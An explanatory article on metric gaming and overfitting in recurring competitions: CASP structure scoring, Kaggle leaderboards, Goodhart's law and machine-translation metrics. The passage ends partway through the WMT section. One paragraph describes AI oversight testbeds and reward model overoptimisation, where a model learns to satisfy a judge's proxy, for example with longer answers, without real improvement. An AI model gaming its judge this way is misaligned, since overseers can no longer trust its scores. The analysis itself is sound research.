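# Metric gaming and overfitting to assessment in recurring competitions

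## How recurring competitions work and where the pressure enters

A recurring competition is a contest that an organiser runs repeatedly with the same kind of task and a published scoring method. Biologists have used one since 1994 to test how well computers predict protein shapes. Translation researchers hold one every year, companies post prediction problems with prize money on the website Kaggle, and developers of AI models compete for places on public leaderboards. In each case a metric, meaning a formula that turns an entry into a number, stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as how useful a protein model would be to a biologist. Metric gaming means raising the number without improving the quality. Overfitting to the test set means fitting a method to chance features of one sample of test items, so that it scores lower on a new sample of the same kind. Both make the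 published result overstate how good the method is.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded early AI research on the basis of very large promises, and in the late 1980s it wanted a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. It adopted what people now call the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and the organiser scores the results on data that the researchers have not seen. The modern version consists of a problem, a dataset split into training and test items, a metric and a public leaderboard. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) says that "anything goes" on the training set; the leaderboard ranks entrants by their scores on the test set.

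In each round, the organiser announces tasks and a metric, entrants submit, the organiser publishes scores, and entrants describe their methods. Everyone then starts the next round knowing more about both the problem and the scoring. The two competitions below differ mainly in when entrants learn more about the scoring.

### CASP

A protein is a chain of small units called residues that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, teams receive the sequence of residues and predict the shape. The predictions are blind because nobody outside the laboratory working out the shape knows it when teams submit their entries, and often the laboratory does not know it yet either.

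According to the organisers' page for the 2026 round, CASP (2026), experimenters tell the organisers about structures they expect to make public soon. The organisers release the sequences from late April to the end of July, and the modelling season ends a month later. Independent scientists serving as assessors then compare the models with experiment, and the round ends with a conference. Assessors may add new metrics but may not compete in the category they judge. Teams must submit an abstract of their method to be recognised by the assessors or give a talk at the conference.

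To keep the answers secret, the organisers of the seventh round set short deadlines, usually three weeks per target for human teams and 48 hours for automatic servers (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*). They had tightened the deadlines because experimental results had leaked in the previous round, but they still had to cancel four of the 104 targets when information came out early. They also hid the teams' names from the assessors until the assessors had presented their results to each other. Each team could submit up to five models per target and had to mark one, "model 1", as its best.

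The most familiar CASP metric is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages the share of residues placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. No team sees its GDT_TS on a target while that target is open, so the pressure enters between rounds. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how methods changed from 2022 to 2024. The winning strategies of 2022 all built on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's neural network, which had transformed the field two years earlier. They included generating very many candidate structures and giving the network better alignments of related sequences. By 2024 most groups used AlphaFold2, many had improved its alignments, and the organisers provided about 8,000 ready-made models for most targets so that teams without large computers could practise picking the best one.

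Generating many candidates and choosing among them remains a leading approach. A joint team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in 2026 by running several prediction engines in parallel and selecting from their output, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, Xinhua, 2026). The number of candidates a team tries is one measure of optimisation pressure, or how hard someone searches for a good score. That pressure is now high in CASP. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions in 2024, compared with 35 groups in the first round.

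### A Kaggle contest

Kaggle, which opened in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017, hosts contests for anyone with a dataset and a question. Entrants get training data with the right answers, called labels, and test data without them. They submit predictions for the test data, or in some contests the code that produces them, and can keep submitting until the deadline.

Soon after each submission to a Kaggle competition, the entrant sees a score and a rank on the public leaderboard, which uses only part of the test set. Kaggle computes the final ranking, the private leaderboard, on the rest. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) note in *Kaggle Chronicles* that an entrant who leads the public leaderboard for a month could in theory finish last on the private one. According to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a Packt handbook for entrants, the split is usually random, and entrants who download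 the test set do not learn which items are public. Packt also describes the final evaluation, for which each entrant picks a few submissions, usually two, before the deadline.

*The Ladder* (2015) uses the Kaggle contest *Photo Quality Prediction* as a test case for leaderboard design. The contest had 12,000 test items, 3,600 public and 8,400 private, and entrants made 1,830 submissions. Each successful submission returned a score on the same 3,600 public items, and entrants could use that score to choose their next submission. This is adaptive reuse of a test set, and CASP has no equivalent within a round. Kaggle also has the slower channel, since top teams usually explain their solutions afterwards. Bönisch and Losaria collected 4,419 such write-ups.

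### Three different failures

People often use "gaming" and "overfitting" for anything that makes a ranking look wrong. It helps to separate three things, because the remedies differ.

GDT_TS can be gamed because it scores only one atom per residue, the alpha carbon in the main chain. It leaves out the side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain and do much of a protein's chemistry. A team that moved all its effort from side chains to the main chain could therefore rise in a GDT_TS ranking with models that a chemist would find less useful. Testing on new proteins would not reveal this, because the team's method would score just as well on those.

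Luboš Motl's team overfitted the test sample in a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. By its own account, it had "played" the leaderboard, adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a sharp peak in the team's results on the public data that did not appear on the private data. The contest used the same metric for both, so the problem lay in the sample.

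Some drops between the two leaderboards have other causes. In the M5 contest on forecasting Walmart sales, many leading teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, but they did not in 2016, and these teams fell far down the private leaderboard. Bönisch and Losaria treat the case as a classic example of tuning to the leaderboard. That seems only partly right, because the public and private data covered different periods and so were not samples from the same distribution.

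Teams can exploit the ranking rule even when the metric is perfect and the supply of test items is endless. A ranking rule turns many scores into one order, and it has to settle questions such as which of a team's five models counts. If the best of the five counts, a team gains by submitting five different guesses, even when it cannot tell which is right. In the 2024 assessment of protein complexes, two groups of methods, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, ranked highest when assessors compared each team's best model. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that their lead shrank when only first models counted. The two groups were good at producing accurate models but had no strong advantage in identifying them, and nothing suggests that they set out to exploit the rule.

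The statistics of testing make the difference between the first two failures more exact. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error of a model f, its average error on the n items of the test set,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

from its expected error on all items of that kind,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the metric, x an item and y its right answer. For R̂ to be a fair estimate of R, the test items must be independent draws from one fixed population, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent of the model. Adaptive reuse breaks the last condition, because the entrant has chosen the model partly by its score on those items. Overfitting is then a gap between R̂ and R. Metric gaming is a gap between R and the quality that people care about, and a larger test set does nothing to close it.

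### Why nobody has to cheat

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written by Kaggle staff, reviews more than a decade of contests and concludes that teams will exploit anything that gives an advantage, "knowingly or unknowingly". Unknowing exploitation matters more, because keeping whatever scores best is enough to produce all three failures.

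A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a contest scores yes-or-no answers by accuracy on 3,600 public items, and an entrant has 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Their public scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,600), or about 0.67 percentage points. If the models erred independently, the best of the hundred would score about 81.7% on average. An entrant who submits that model has done nothing improper, but should expect it to score only about 80% on the private items. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, and chance differences between the public and private items can hide it. In the photo contest, the 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, apparently because the public part happened to contain more hard cases.

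Selection also favors changes that benefit from the metric's faults. One change to a method may improve the protein model, while another may only suit the scoring formula. A team that looks only at the score cannot tell them apart, so it keeps both. Over several rounds, other teams copy the published methods, including the parts that only suited the formula.

### Goodhart's law

The general name for this is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal,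 from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not very rare, optimising hard for the measure tends to lead to them, which can harm the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide the law by mechanism and arrive at four variants.

- Regressional. The metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an entry ten points above the average is on average only five points better. In the Higgs contest, later resampling showed that first place was solid but that second and third could have changed places. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric escapes this effect.
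- Extremal. At very high scores the old relation between metric and goal may no longer hold. Median GDT_TS for single proteins has passed 90, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that agreement is now about as close as the uncertainty of the experiments allows, so a further point may say little about the real molecule.
- Causal. Someone raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. In a Kaggle contest on finding artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps unchanged, and Sculley and colleagues report that entrants could easily predict the labels from the file data without detecting any signal.
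- Adversarial. Another party with different aims acts on the metric. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) warns that a team might overfit the public leaderboard on purpose, to discourage rivals from making a final submission.

Selection alone produces the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. The causal variant requires someone to intervene, and the adversarial variant requires a second party, which competitions always have. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a case as adversarial when an organiser uses a reward to tie other people's aims to a metric, as a prize does. The organiser wants good predictions. The entrants want them too, but they also want to win. Most of the time, making better predictions helps them do so.

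An oversight testbed is a fixed set of tasks, judges and scoring rules that researchers use to measure how well humans or weaker models can supervise a stronger AI system. Some testbeds use "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts check the outcome. A testbed resembles a recurring competition because research groups try one supervision method after another on the same tasks, publish what scored well and build on it. The judge's verdict is also a metric that a model can learn to satisfy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models optimised against a fixed stand-in for human judgement, illustrates this with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the stand-in may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

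## What GDT_TS rewards and what it misses

GDT_TS, the total score of the global distance test, depends only on where a model places its alpha carbons. CASP assessors have used it since the third round in 1998 (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016, *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*). It reflects the accuracy of side chains, bond geometry and the arrangement of a large protein's parts only to the extent that these correlate with well-placed alpha carbons. The strength of that correlation has varied from round to round.

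### From coordinates to a score

The calculation pairs each alpha carbon in the model with the same residue's alpha carbon in the experimental structure. The two sets of coordinates have no common frame, so a program rotates and shifts the model to superimpose it on the experimental structure. One superposition may fit the core of the protein closely but leave a loop far away, while another fits everything moderately well. For each cutoff distance, the program looks for the superposition that brings the most residues within that distance.

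Studer, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes*, describe how their software, OpenStructure, carries out the search:

1. It takes a short stretch of residues and finds the rotation and shift that best fit that stretch to the experimental structure.
2. It applies the same movement to the whole model.
3. It collects all the residues that now lie within the cutoff, fits again on that new set, and continues until the set stops changing.

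The program does this from many starting stretches, between 7 and 48 residues long, and keeps the largest set it finds. If P_d is the percentage of the protein's residues in the largest set for a cutoff of d ångströms, then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

A stricter version, GDT_HA (for "high accuracy"), came in with the 2006 round and halves every cutoff:

GDT_HA = (P₀.₅ + P₁ + P₂ + P₄) / 4.

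Because the search does not try every superposition, two programs can give the same model different scores. OpenStructure's documentation compares its *GDT* function with LGA, the program CASP uses, on the models from the 2022 round. Their scores were within 2 points of each other in 96.5% of cases, and the largest difference was 7.39 points.

Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein places 15 residues within 0.5 Å of their true positions, 40 within 1 Å, 60 within 2 Å, 80 within 4 Å and 90 within 8 Å. GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5, and GDT_HA is (15 + 40 + 60 + 80) / 4 = 48.75. The formulas share three of their four terms, so the scores always differ by a quarter of the difference between the percentage of residues within 8 Å and the percentage within 0.5 Å. Li and colleagues found that GDT_HA was generally 10 to 20 points lower than GDT_TS for the same models.

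With the superposition held fixed, the formulas amount to a scale of credit for each residue:

| Distance from true position | Credit in GDT_TS | Credit in GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 Å | full | full |
| 0.5 to 1 Å | full | three quarters |
| 1 to 2 Å | three quarters | half |
| 2 to 4 Å | half | a quarter |
| 4 to 8 Å | a quarter | none |
| beyond 8 Å | none | none |

In the 100-residue protein, full credit for one residue is worth one point. Reducing a residue's distance from its true position from 8.1 to 7.9 Å therefore gains 0.25 points, while reducing it from 7.9 to 4.1 Å, a change nineteen times as large, gains nothing. Over a whole protein these steps partly average out, because residues lie at many different distances. But *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* argues that sampling only four cutoffs still makes GDT_TS less reliable, and proposes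 using the whole curve of P_d against d.

### Why a coarse score suited the early rounds

Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019) recall in *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* that getting most alpha carbons reasonably close was a substantial achievement in the first rounds. Teams often started from a template, the known structure of a related protein, and many attempts to improve it made it worse. Assessors needed a score that could pick out whatever was right in a mostly wrong model. The 8 Å cutoff did this by giving some credit for a rough outline of the fold.

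The obvious alternative was the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD, which squares the distance dᵢ between each pair of alpha carbons, averages the squares and takes the root:

RMSD = √((1/n) Σ dᵢ²).

RMSD squares each error, so a few bad residues can strongly affect it. Suppose a model places 90 of 100 residues within 0.5 Å of their true positions, but the other ten form a floppy tail that is 30 Å off. If the superposition fits the good part, the RMSD is about 9.5 Å. A second model with every residue 5 Å off scores better, with an RMSD of 5 Å, although no part of it is accurate. GDT_TS gives the first model 90 and the second 25, which is the order most biologists would want.

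RMSD can also reward incomplete models. It covers only the residues that appear in both structures, so a team could improve its RMSD by leaving out the parts it was unsure of. GDT_TS divides by the length of the experimental structure, so every missing residue counts as a miss. Studer and colleagues report that the field has largely abandoned RMSD for this kind of comparison, for these reasons and because it is so sensitive to one part of a protein moving relative to another.

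### What alpha carbons leave out

A model with accurately placed alpha carbons can still have misplaced side chains, overlapping atoms, or bonds twisted into shapes that no real protein adopts. The positions of the alpha carbons constrain the rest of the molecule, but not enough to rule out these errors.

A less obvious gap is that GDT_TS does not penalise crowding. It gives credit when the right residue is near its true position and deducts nothing when wrong residues are there too. Sadreyev, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *Structure similarity measure with penalty for close non-equivalent residues*, show that this can favour models that are too compact. They took about 27,000 pairs of distantly related protein domains, which are compact parts of a protein, and shrank one domain of each pair uniformly towards its centre. On average, GDT_TS did not fall until the domain had shrunk by about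 5%, and in 40% of pairs mild shrinking raised it. Shrinking also raised the scores of 48 of 125 models that the automatic server Robetta had submitted in the 2008 round.

Squeezing can raise a model's score when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose a residue in a loop could be in either of two places 14 Å apart, and the modeller cannot tell which. A model that commits to one place, and gets within 5 Å when the choice is right, earns a quarter of the credit half the time. A model that puts the residue halfway between them, 7 Å from each, earns a quarter every time, although the real protein never has a residue there. If the modeller could place the residue within 1 Å, committing would be better. Hedging therefore helps most where prediction is poor. This fits the finding by Sadreyev and colleagues that the distortions mattered most for models of middling quality built from distant relatives.

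Sadreyev and colleagues also found distorted models among the real entries of 2008, including helices squashed along their axis that still scored well. Assessors had noticed the effect in earlier rounds, and it was more pronounced by 2008. Sadreyev and colleagues point out that an automatic method trained on GDT_TS could arrive at such shapes by itself, because these shapes lower the risk of a large loss, but they do not show that any particular server had learned to do this.

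The corrected score subtracts a penalty for wrong residues close by, and its correlation with GDT_TS across targets is 0.99. That correlation compares averages over the ten best first models from the servers on each target, and most of the variation in such averages comes from some proteins being harder than others. Two scores can rank proteins by difficulty almost identically and still rank two rival models differently.

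GDT_TS can also err by being too harsh when a model gets the orientation of domains wrong. If a model predicts two domains of equal size perfectly but joins them at the wrong angle, a superposition that fits one domain will misplace most of the other, so GDT_TS may be not far above 50. CASP organisers reduce the problem by cutting targets into evaluation units and scoring each unit separately. Deciding how to cut a target requires judgement. As Croll and colleagues explain, the decision depends partly on whether any team got the orientation right, so units tend to grow as teams improve, which can hide some of the progress.

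Cutting does not always help. One target in the 2018 round, T0999-D2, belonged to a family of proteins that close up when they bind a small molecule. Good templates existed for both the open and the closed form, but the experimental structure was open, so a team's GDT_TS depended mainly on which template it had picked. A closed model could have accurately represented the same protein in another state.

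The effect of length is less clear. In the 2024 round, Yuan and colleagues found lower scores for larger evaluation units. They attribute this mainly to the score's use of the same cutoffs for proteins of every size, even though small errors in angle add up to larger displacements along a longer structure. However, *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* (Hýsková, Maršálková and Šimeček, 2026) found that scores rose with length in a set of chains of 20 to 400 residues, and that the shortest chains tended to do worst. The two sets contain different kinds of protein, so the results can both be right. Either way, a GDT_TS of 70 does not represent the same achievement on a small protein as on a large one. For this reason, TM-score, another popular measure of overall fit, uses a distance scale that changes with length.

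Experimental uncertainty sets a limit on very high scores, partly because parts of a protein move and a published structure often records only one of their positions. Li and colleagues estimated the effect by scoring models against sets of slightly different structures that were consistent with the same experiment. The typical standard deviation of GDT_TS reached 0.3 points for structures from X-ray crystallography and 1.23 for structures from nuclear magnetic resonance. In a 100-residue protein, bringing one residue within one more distance cutoff raises the score by about 0.3 points.

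CASP's organisers were more cautious in a document on metrics for the 2018 round, suggesting that it might be wise to discount differences between scores above 90. Their concerns were flexible regions, distortions caused by crystal packing, and bound molecules that the teams hadn't been told about. Standard tools now score in or near that range. On 1,337 protein chains released between 2022 and 2024, Hýsková and colleagues measured a median GDT_TS of 94 for AlphaFold2, and of 90 and 89 for two faster programs.

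### The torsion test of 2018

Croll and colleagues made the most direct test of what the standard scores missed when they assessed the template-based category in the 2018 round, which covered 61 evaluation units and 99 groups. Their main ranking, carried over from the previous round, gave a third of its weight to GDT_HA, a third to three measures of local structure and a third to how well each group had estimated its own errors. Entries from Yang Zhang's laboratory came first, third and fifth. A7D, DeepMind's entry with the first version of AlphaFold, came fourth.

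Croll and colleagues then scored the same models by their torsion angles. A torsion angle describes the twist about a bond, and the twists along the chain largely determine its detailed shape. For each angle, they calculated

Γ = (1 − cos Δ) / 2,

where Δ is the difference between model and experiment. A correct angle gives 0, and an angle that is wrong by 180° gives 1. The backbone score is the average of Γ over three angles per residue. The side-chain score uses the first two angles of each side chain. It gives the second angle less and less weight as the first goes wrong, since the end of a side chain that starts in the wrong direction cannot be right in any useful sense. It also gives less weight to side chains on the surface, where the experiment often cannot determine a single position. The combined torsion-only score gives two thirds of its weight to the backbone and one third to side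 chains.

In the torsion ranking, the Zhang laboratory's entries fell into the bottom fifth of all groups. Croll and colleagues compared this ranking with a version of the main formula that omitted the error estimates, so how teams reported their confidence cannot explain the fall.

On T0981-D5, a hard target of roughly 130 residues, the two best models by the standard formula without error estimates came from A7D and Zhang-Server. Their alpha carbons matched the experimental structure about equally well. Both were close in the core and deviated on two long hairpins. A7D's model stayed first in the torsion ranking, but Zhang-Server's got the lowest possible score.

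| T0981-D5 | A7D | Zhang-Server |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score without error estimates (z-score, higher is better) | 1.77 | 0.98 |
| Torsion-only score (z-score, higher is better) | 1.49 | 0 |
| Backbone angle error (0 to 1) | 0.123 | 0.211 |
| Side-chain angle error (0 to 1) | 0.234 | 0.370 |

The second-ranked model had implausible geometry as well as being inaccurate. Thirty-six of its peptide bonds (28%), the links between one residue and the next, were either twisted by more than 30° or in the flipped "cis" form. Real proteins almost never contain bonds twisted that far, and the cis form occurs in about 5% of prolines and 0.03% of other residues. The model also had 33 side chains (26%) in conformations that proteins rarely adopt, and 65 residues (51%) with backbone angles outside the favoured regions of the Ramachandran plot, a standard chart of the angle pairs that leave room for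 the atoms. The A7D model had about as many outliers on that chart as the experimental structure.

Another target, T0965-D1, suggests how such models come about. One team's modelling corrected a peptide bond that was in the wrong form in the template and moved the alpha carbons of the eight surrounding residues closer to their true positions, but two nearby bonds ended up severely twisted. A team judging that change by alpha-carbon distance would count it as an improvement and keep it.

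The standard formula combined GDT_HA with local scores that cover all non-hydrogen atoms, but it still did not expose the bad geometry. The weakness therefore applies to distance-based scoring more generally, not only to scores that use one atom per residue, such as GDT_TS.

The three Zhang entries should probably count as one case because they shared a pipeline, in which a neural network predicted which residues touch and the modelling program then pulled the structure towards those contacts. A7D did well on both kinds of accuracy, which shows that no team had to choose between them. There is good evidence that the scoring let a method with poor local geometry reach the top of the field, but it doesn't show that the laboratory gave up geometry for points, or even that it knew about the problem. A group that kept whichever version of its method scored best on past targets would have had little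 reason to notice the poor geometry.

The torsion score has its own faults. If the true structure is a bundle of helices, a model that joins them into one long helix would score almost as well as the correct fold, because nearly all of its local angles are right. Experimental structures also contain more errors in torsion angles than in alpha-carbon positions. Croll and colleagues therefore advise against ranking by torsions alone.

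In its document for the 2018 round, CASP records a dispute over how much local geometry matters, and says it was still unclear how often faults in it could be "trivially refined away" afterwards. If standard software can repair the geometry in a minute, ignoring it in the score does very little harm. Such easy repair is plausible for small clashes and slightly strained bonds, but less so for T0981-D5, because software that makes small adjustments will seldom turn a flipped peptide bond over. CASP's policy was to insist on good geometry anyway, so that the question would not arise.

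### Usefulness for solving crystal structures

Torsions and distances don't directly show whether a model is useful to a biologist. Croll and colleagues also tested one practical use, molecular replacement. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records the strength of the diffracted rays but not their phases, which are needed to work out the structure. In molecular replacement, a program can try to place a sufficiently accurate model in the crystal and estimate the phases from it.

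Diffraction data were available for 27 of the 61 evaluation units. The assessors laid each model over the known structure and calculated how much adding it to the rest of the crystal improved the fit to the data. They measured the improvement as a log-likelihood gain, and a gain of 60 or more nearly always means that a full search would have succeeded. They used the best of each group's five models because crystallographers usually try several.

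The resulting ranking differed greatly from the main one. A7D narrowly ranked first when the groups' error estimates were ignored, but when they were used, the models from BAKER-ROSETTASERVER, nineteenth in the main ranking, were clearly more useful. The estimates let the program give less weight to atoms that are probably wrong. For the target T1002-D3, they raised the gain from one of the server's models from 989 to 3,186, while the best model from any group without such weighting reached 1,053. A7D may have lost ground by misunderstanding the instructions, which did not make clear whether to estimate errors relative to the whole chain or to the local domain. Its estimates were often ten to a hundred times larger than the assessors expected.

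Molecular replacement requires a good share of all the atoms to be quite accurate, and once an atom is more than a certain distance from its correct position, the size of the error makes no difference. A model with an excellent core and a very inaccurate remainder can therefore be more useful than one that is mediocre throughout. GDT_TS gives both models partial credit and may rank the mediocre one higher.

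The rankings disagree partly because the main one used each group's first model, while the crystallographic one used the best of five and covered fewer than half of the units. The torsion score didn't correlate particularly well with usefulness either, so it can't be treated as the standard for judging the distance scores. Most of the ten groups with the most useful models did well on both the torsion and distance scores, but many other groups with similar scores produced less useful models.

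The same test also provides the best evidence that the field's progress did more than raise scores. It also made models much better for a purpose that the main rankings, based mainly on distance, did not measure. In 2006, when assessors had last applied the test to this category, the best model was more useful than the best template for 5 of 12 evaluation units. In 2018 it was more useful for 26 of 27, even though the assessors gave the templates an advantage by also allowing combinations of several. The exception was T0999-D2, the protein that could be open or closed.

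For the 2008 round, *The other 90% of the protein* (2009) introduced six measures that cover all the atoms, including clashes, hydrogen bonds and side-chain positions. Groups excelled at different things, but good results on the six measures correlated robustly with accurate alpha carbons. Ten years later, Croll and colleagues found that their new measures correlated poorly with the traditional ones. The difference could reflect Goodhart's law at work over five rounds, but the comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two assessments used different measures and the earlier one looked only at models with above-average GDT scores.

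### What entrants do with the score

Developers write openly about using CASP's scores and past CASP targets to develop their methods. The team behind the modelling server *CABS-fold* tested and optimised its protocol on targets from the 2008 round, then entered the 2010 round as a blind test. It judged the results by GDT_TS, and in the great majority of cases its models scored higher than the average of the server models it had started from. *A multi-template combination algorithm for protein comparative modeling* uses 23 targets from the 2006 round and reports an average GDT_TS of 86.7 with several templates, against 81.0 with one. This is normal practice, so the score influences a method well before any assessor sees the method.

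*Sorting protein decoys by machine-learning-to-rank* compares programs that try to pick the best model out of many candidates. On targets from the 2014 round of CASP, all the programs did better when judged by GDT_TS than by TM-score. The paper's explanation is that most of them take part in CASP, where GDT_TS is the official metric. That may be right, but the same programs showed no significant difference between the two metrics on a second collection of models, where tuning to GDT_TS would be expected to help too. Something about the 2014 targets may explain the gap just as well.

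Score and method are most closely linked in programs that choose among candidate models. The review *Machine Learning Approaches for Quality Assessment of Protein Structures* explains that these programs aim for estimates that correlate with GDT_TS, TM-score or lDDT, and that their developers treat the computed scores as the ground truth. lDDT compares the distances between neighbouring atoms in the model with the same distances in the experimental structure, so it needs no superposition. The programs learn no other standard of quality. A team that generates thousands of candidates and submits the one with the highest predicted score is therefore selecting directly for the score, and its choice ignores whatever the score doesn't measure.

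*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes a confidence measure built into AlphaFold2, pLDDT, which predicts the lDDT score calculated on alpha carbons alone. Hýsková and colleagues had AlphaFold2 make five predictions for each protein and kept the one with the highest confidence. AlphaFold2's developers found that side chains were highly accurate wherever the backbone was, although a focus on alpha carbons might be expected to make them worse. This may be because a method this good gets the backbone right by modelling the whole molecule well, and no longer gains much from tricks that improve the alpha carbons at the expense of everything else.

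None of these accounts describes anyone accepting worse chemistry for a higher score, or shows how often a fault persisted because people chose by the metric.

### Physical validity in 2024

The 2018 pattern appeared in a milder form in the 2024 assessment of single proteins. Yuan and colleagues report that the winning groups typically excelled in GDT_HA and in a calculated estimate of how useful a model would be for molecular replacement. They often did less well on MolProbity, a program that checks a structure for clashes and for unlikely backbone and side-chain angles without comparing it to the experimental structure. MolProbity scores varied widely between groups and did not correlate with similarity to the experimental structure. The assessors gave MolProbity a sixteenth of the total weight because a larger share would have changed the ranking considerably.

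The weak MolProbity results do not necessarily mean that the winning models were physically wrong. The experimental structures scored no better than the top tenth of models for each target, and they had more backbone outliers than those models. Some of these outliers are probably mistakes in the experimental structures, since the targets with poor MolProbity scores were also the ones that agreed least with the predictions. Others may be real, because proteins do contain bent helices and other irregular stretches. Yuan and colleagues found that current methods tend to replace these with regular ones. A model can thus get a better MolProbity score than the experimental structure by smoothing out a real irregularity, so a team that set out to maximise MolProbity would also be gaming a metric.

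Yuan and colleagues also looked at side chains separately. Their first measure required a superposition, and they worried that it largely repeated the backbone scores. They therefore counted how many side-chain angles came within 40° of the experimental ones, which does not depend on the backbone's position. The leading groups remained largely the same, with only small differences between them. By 2024, then, the side-chain rankings by distance and by chemistry had become similar.

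## When entries are optimised directly for the score: machine translation

Entrants in the yearly WMT tasks can come much closer to calculating their own scores than CASP teams, who cannot calculate GDT_TS on an open target because they do not have the true structure. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, began as a workshop in 2006. In its general translation task, the organisers release new texts, teams send back translations, and both human annotators and automatic metrics score the results. In the 2026 round, teams had two weeks between the release of the texts and the deadline (WMT, 2026). Many of the automatic metrics are neural networks that anyone can download, so a team can run them on its own translations and submit whichever score best.

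### How a learned metric scores a translation

Older metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or strings of characters that a translation shares with a reference, which is normally a professional's translation of the same text. They give low scores to good translations that use different words. Learned metrics are designed to predict the score that a human judge would give. COMET, one of the most widely used, passes the source text, the candidate translation and the reference through a neural network trained on many languages, which turns each text into a list of numbers. A smaller network computes a score from these lists. COMET's developers trained it on translations that people had rated, adjusting it until its scores came close to the ratings. MetricX, Google's equivalent, is also trained on human ratings but predicts a penalty for errors, so lower scores are better.

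Some learned metrics, known as quality estimation metrics, need only the source and the candidate. CometKiwi is the reference-free relative of COMET.

*MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) compares two learned metrics, the reference-based BLEURT and a reference-free version of MetricX, with human ratings of English–German translations. For individual translations, BLEURT agreed with the ratings in 57.5% of comparisons and MetricX in 59.1%, where guessing would have given 33%. For whole systems, both agreed in 76.9%. A team that uses a metric to choose among candidates relies on its scores for individual translations, which are less accurate.

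### Choosing translations by their score

A translation model assigns probabilities to a huge number of possible translations. In greedy decoding, the simplest method, the program takes the most probable next word at every step. Alternatively, it can sample N candidates and use a metric to choose one. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes two ways of making that choice.

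In reranking, a reference-free metric f scores each candidate y, and the program keeps the best:

ŷ = argmax f(y).

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, uses a metric M that needs a reference. The true reference is secret, so the program treats the other candidates as stand-ins and picks the candidate most similar to them on average:

ŷ = argmax (1/(N − 1)) Σ M(y, y′), summing over the other candidates y′.

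Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the candidate that agrees best with the others. Each of them might be close to the right answer, so this candidate has the lowest expected loss. Reranking 20 candidates takes 20 runs of the metric, while MBR takes 380 because it compares each candidate with the other 19. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) points out that neither method can produce anything better than the best candidate in the pool.

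Either method can also choose worse than a human would. Suppose a program samples three candidate translations of the French sentence "Il a failli rater son train" (he nearly missed his train). For simplicity, let the metric be word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences. The organisers' secret reference is "He came close to missing his train".

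| Candidate | Average overlap with the other two | Overlap with the reference | Right meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He missed his train | 0.82 | 0.55 | no |
| He nearly missed his train | 0.78 | 0.50 | yes |
| He missed the train | 0.71 | 0.36 | no |

MBR picks the first candidate, although any human judge would pick the second. The first also scores higher against the reference, so the team gains points by submitting a wrong translation. COMET would probably penalise the missing "nearly" more heavily than word overlap does. But the same problem can occur with any error that a metric penalises too lightly, especially if several candidates share it.

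Teams can also use a metric earlier, while building the model. They can keep only the training examples that score well, or train the model with the score as a reward so that its translations score higher.

### Automatic and human rankings in 2024 and 2025

The general task's official ranking comes from human evaluation. For most language pairs, annotators mark the errors in each passage and then give it a score from 0 to 100. The organisers also combine several metrics into an automatic ranking, AutoRank. In both 2024 and 2025, one system that had used metrics in this way dominated AutoRank but did less well with the annotators.

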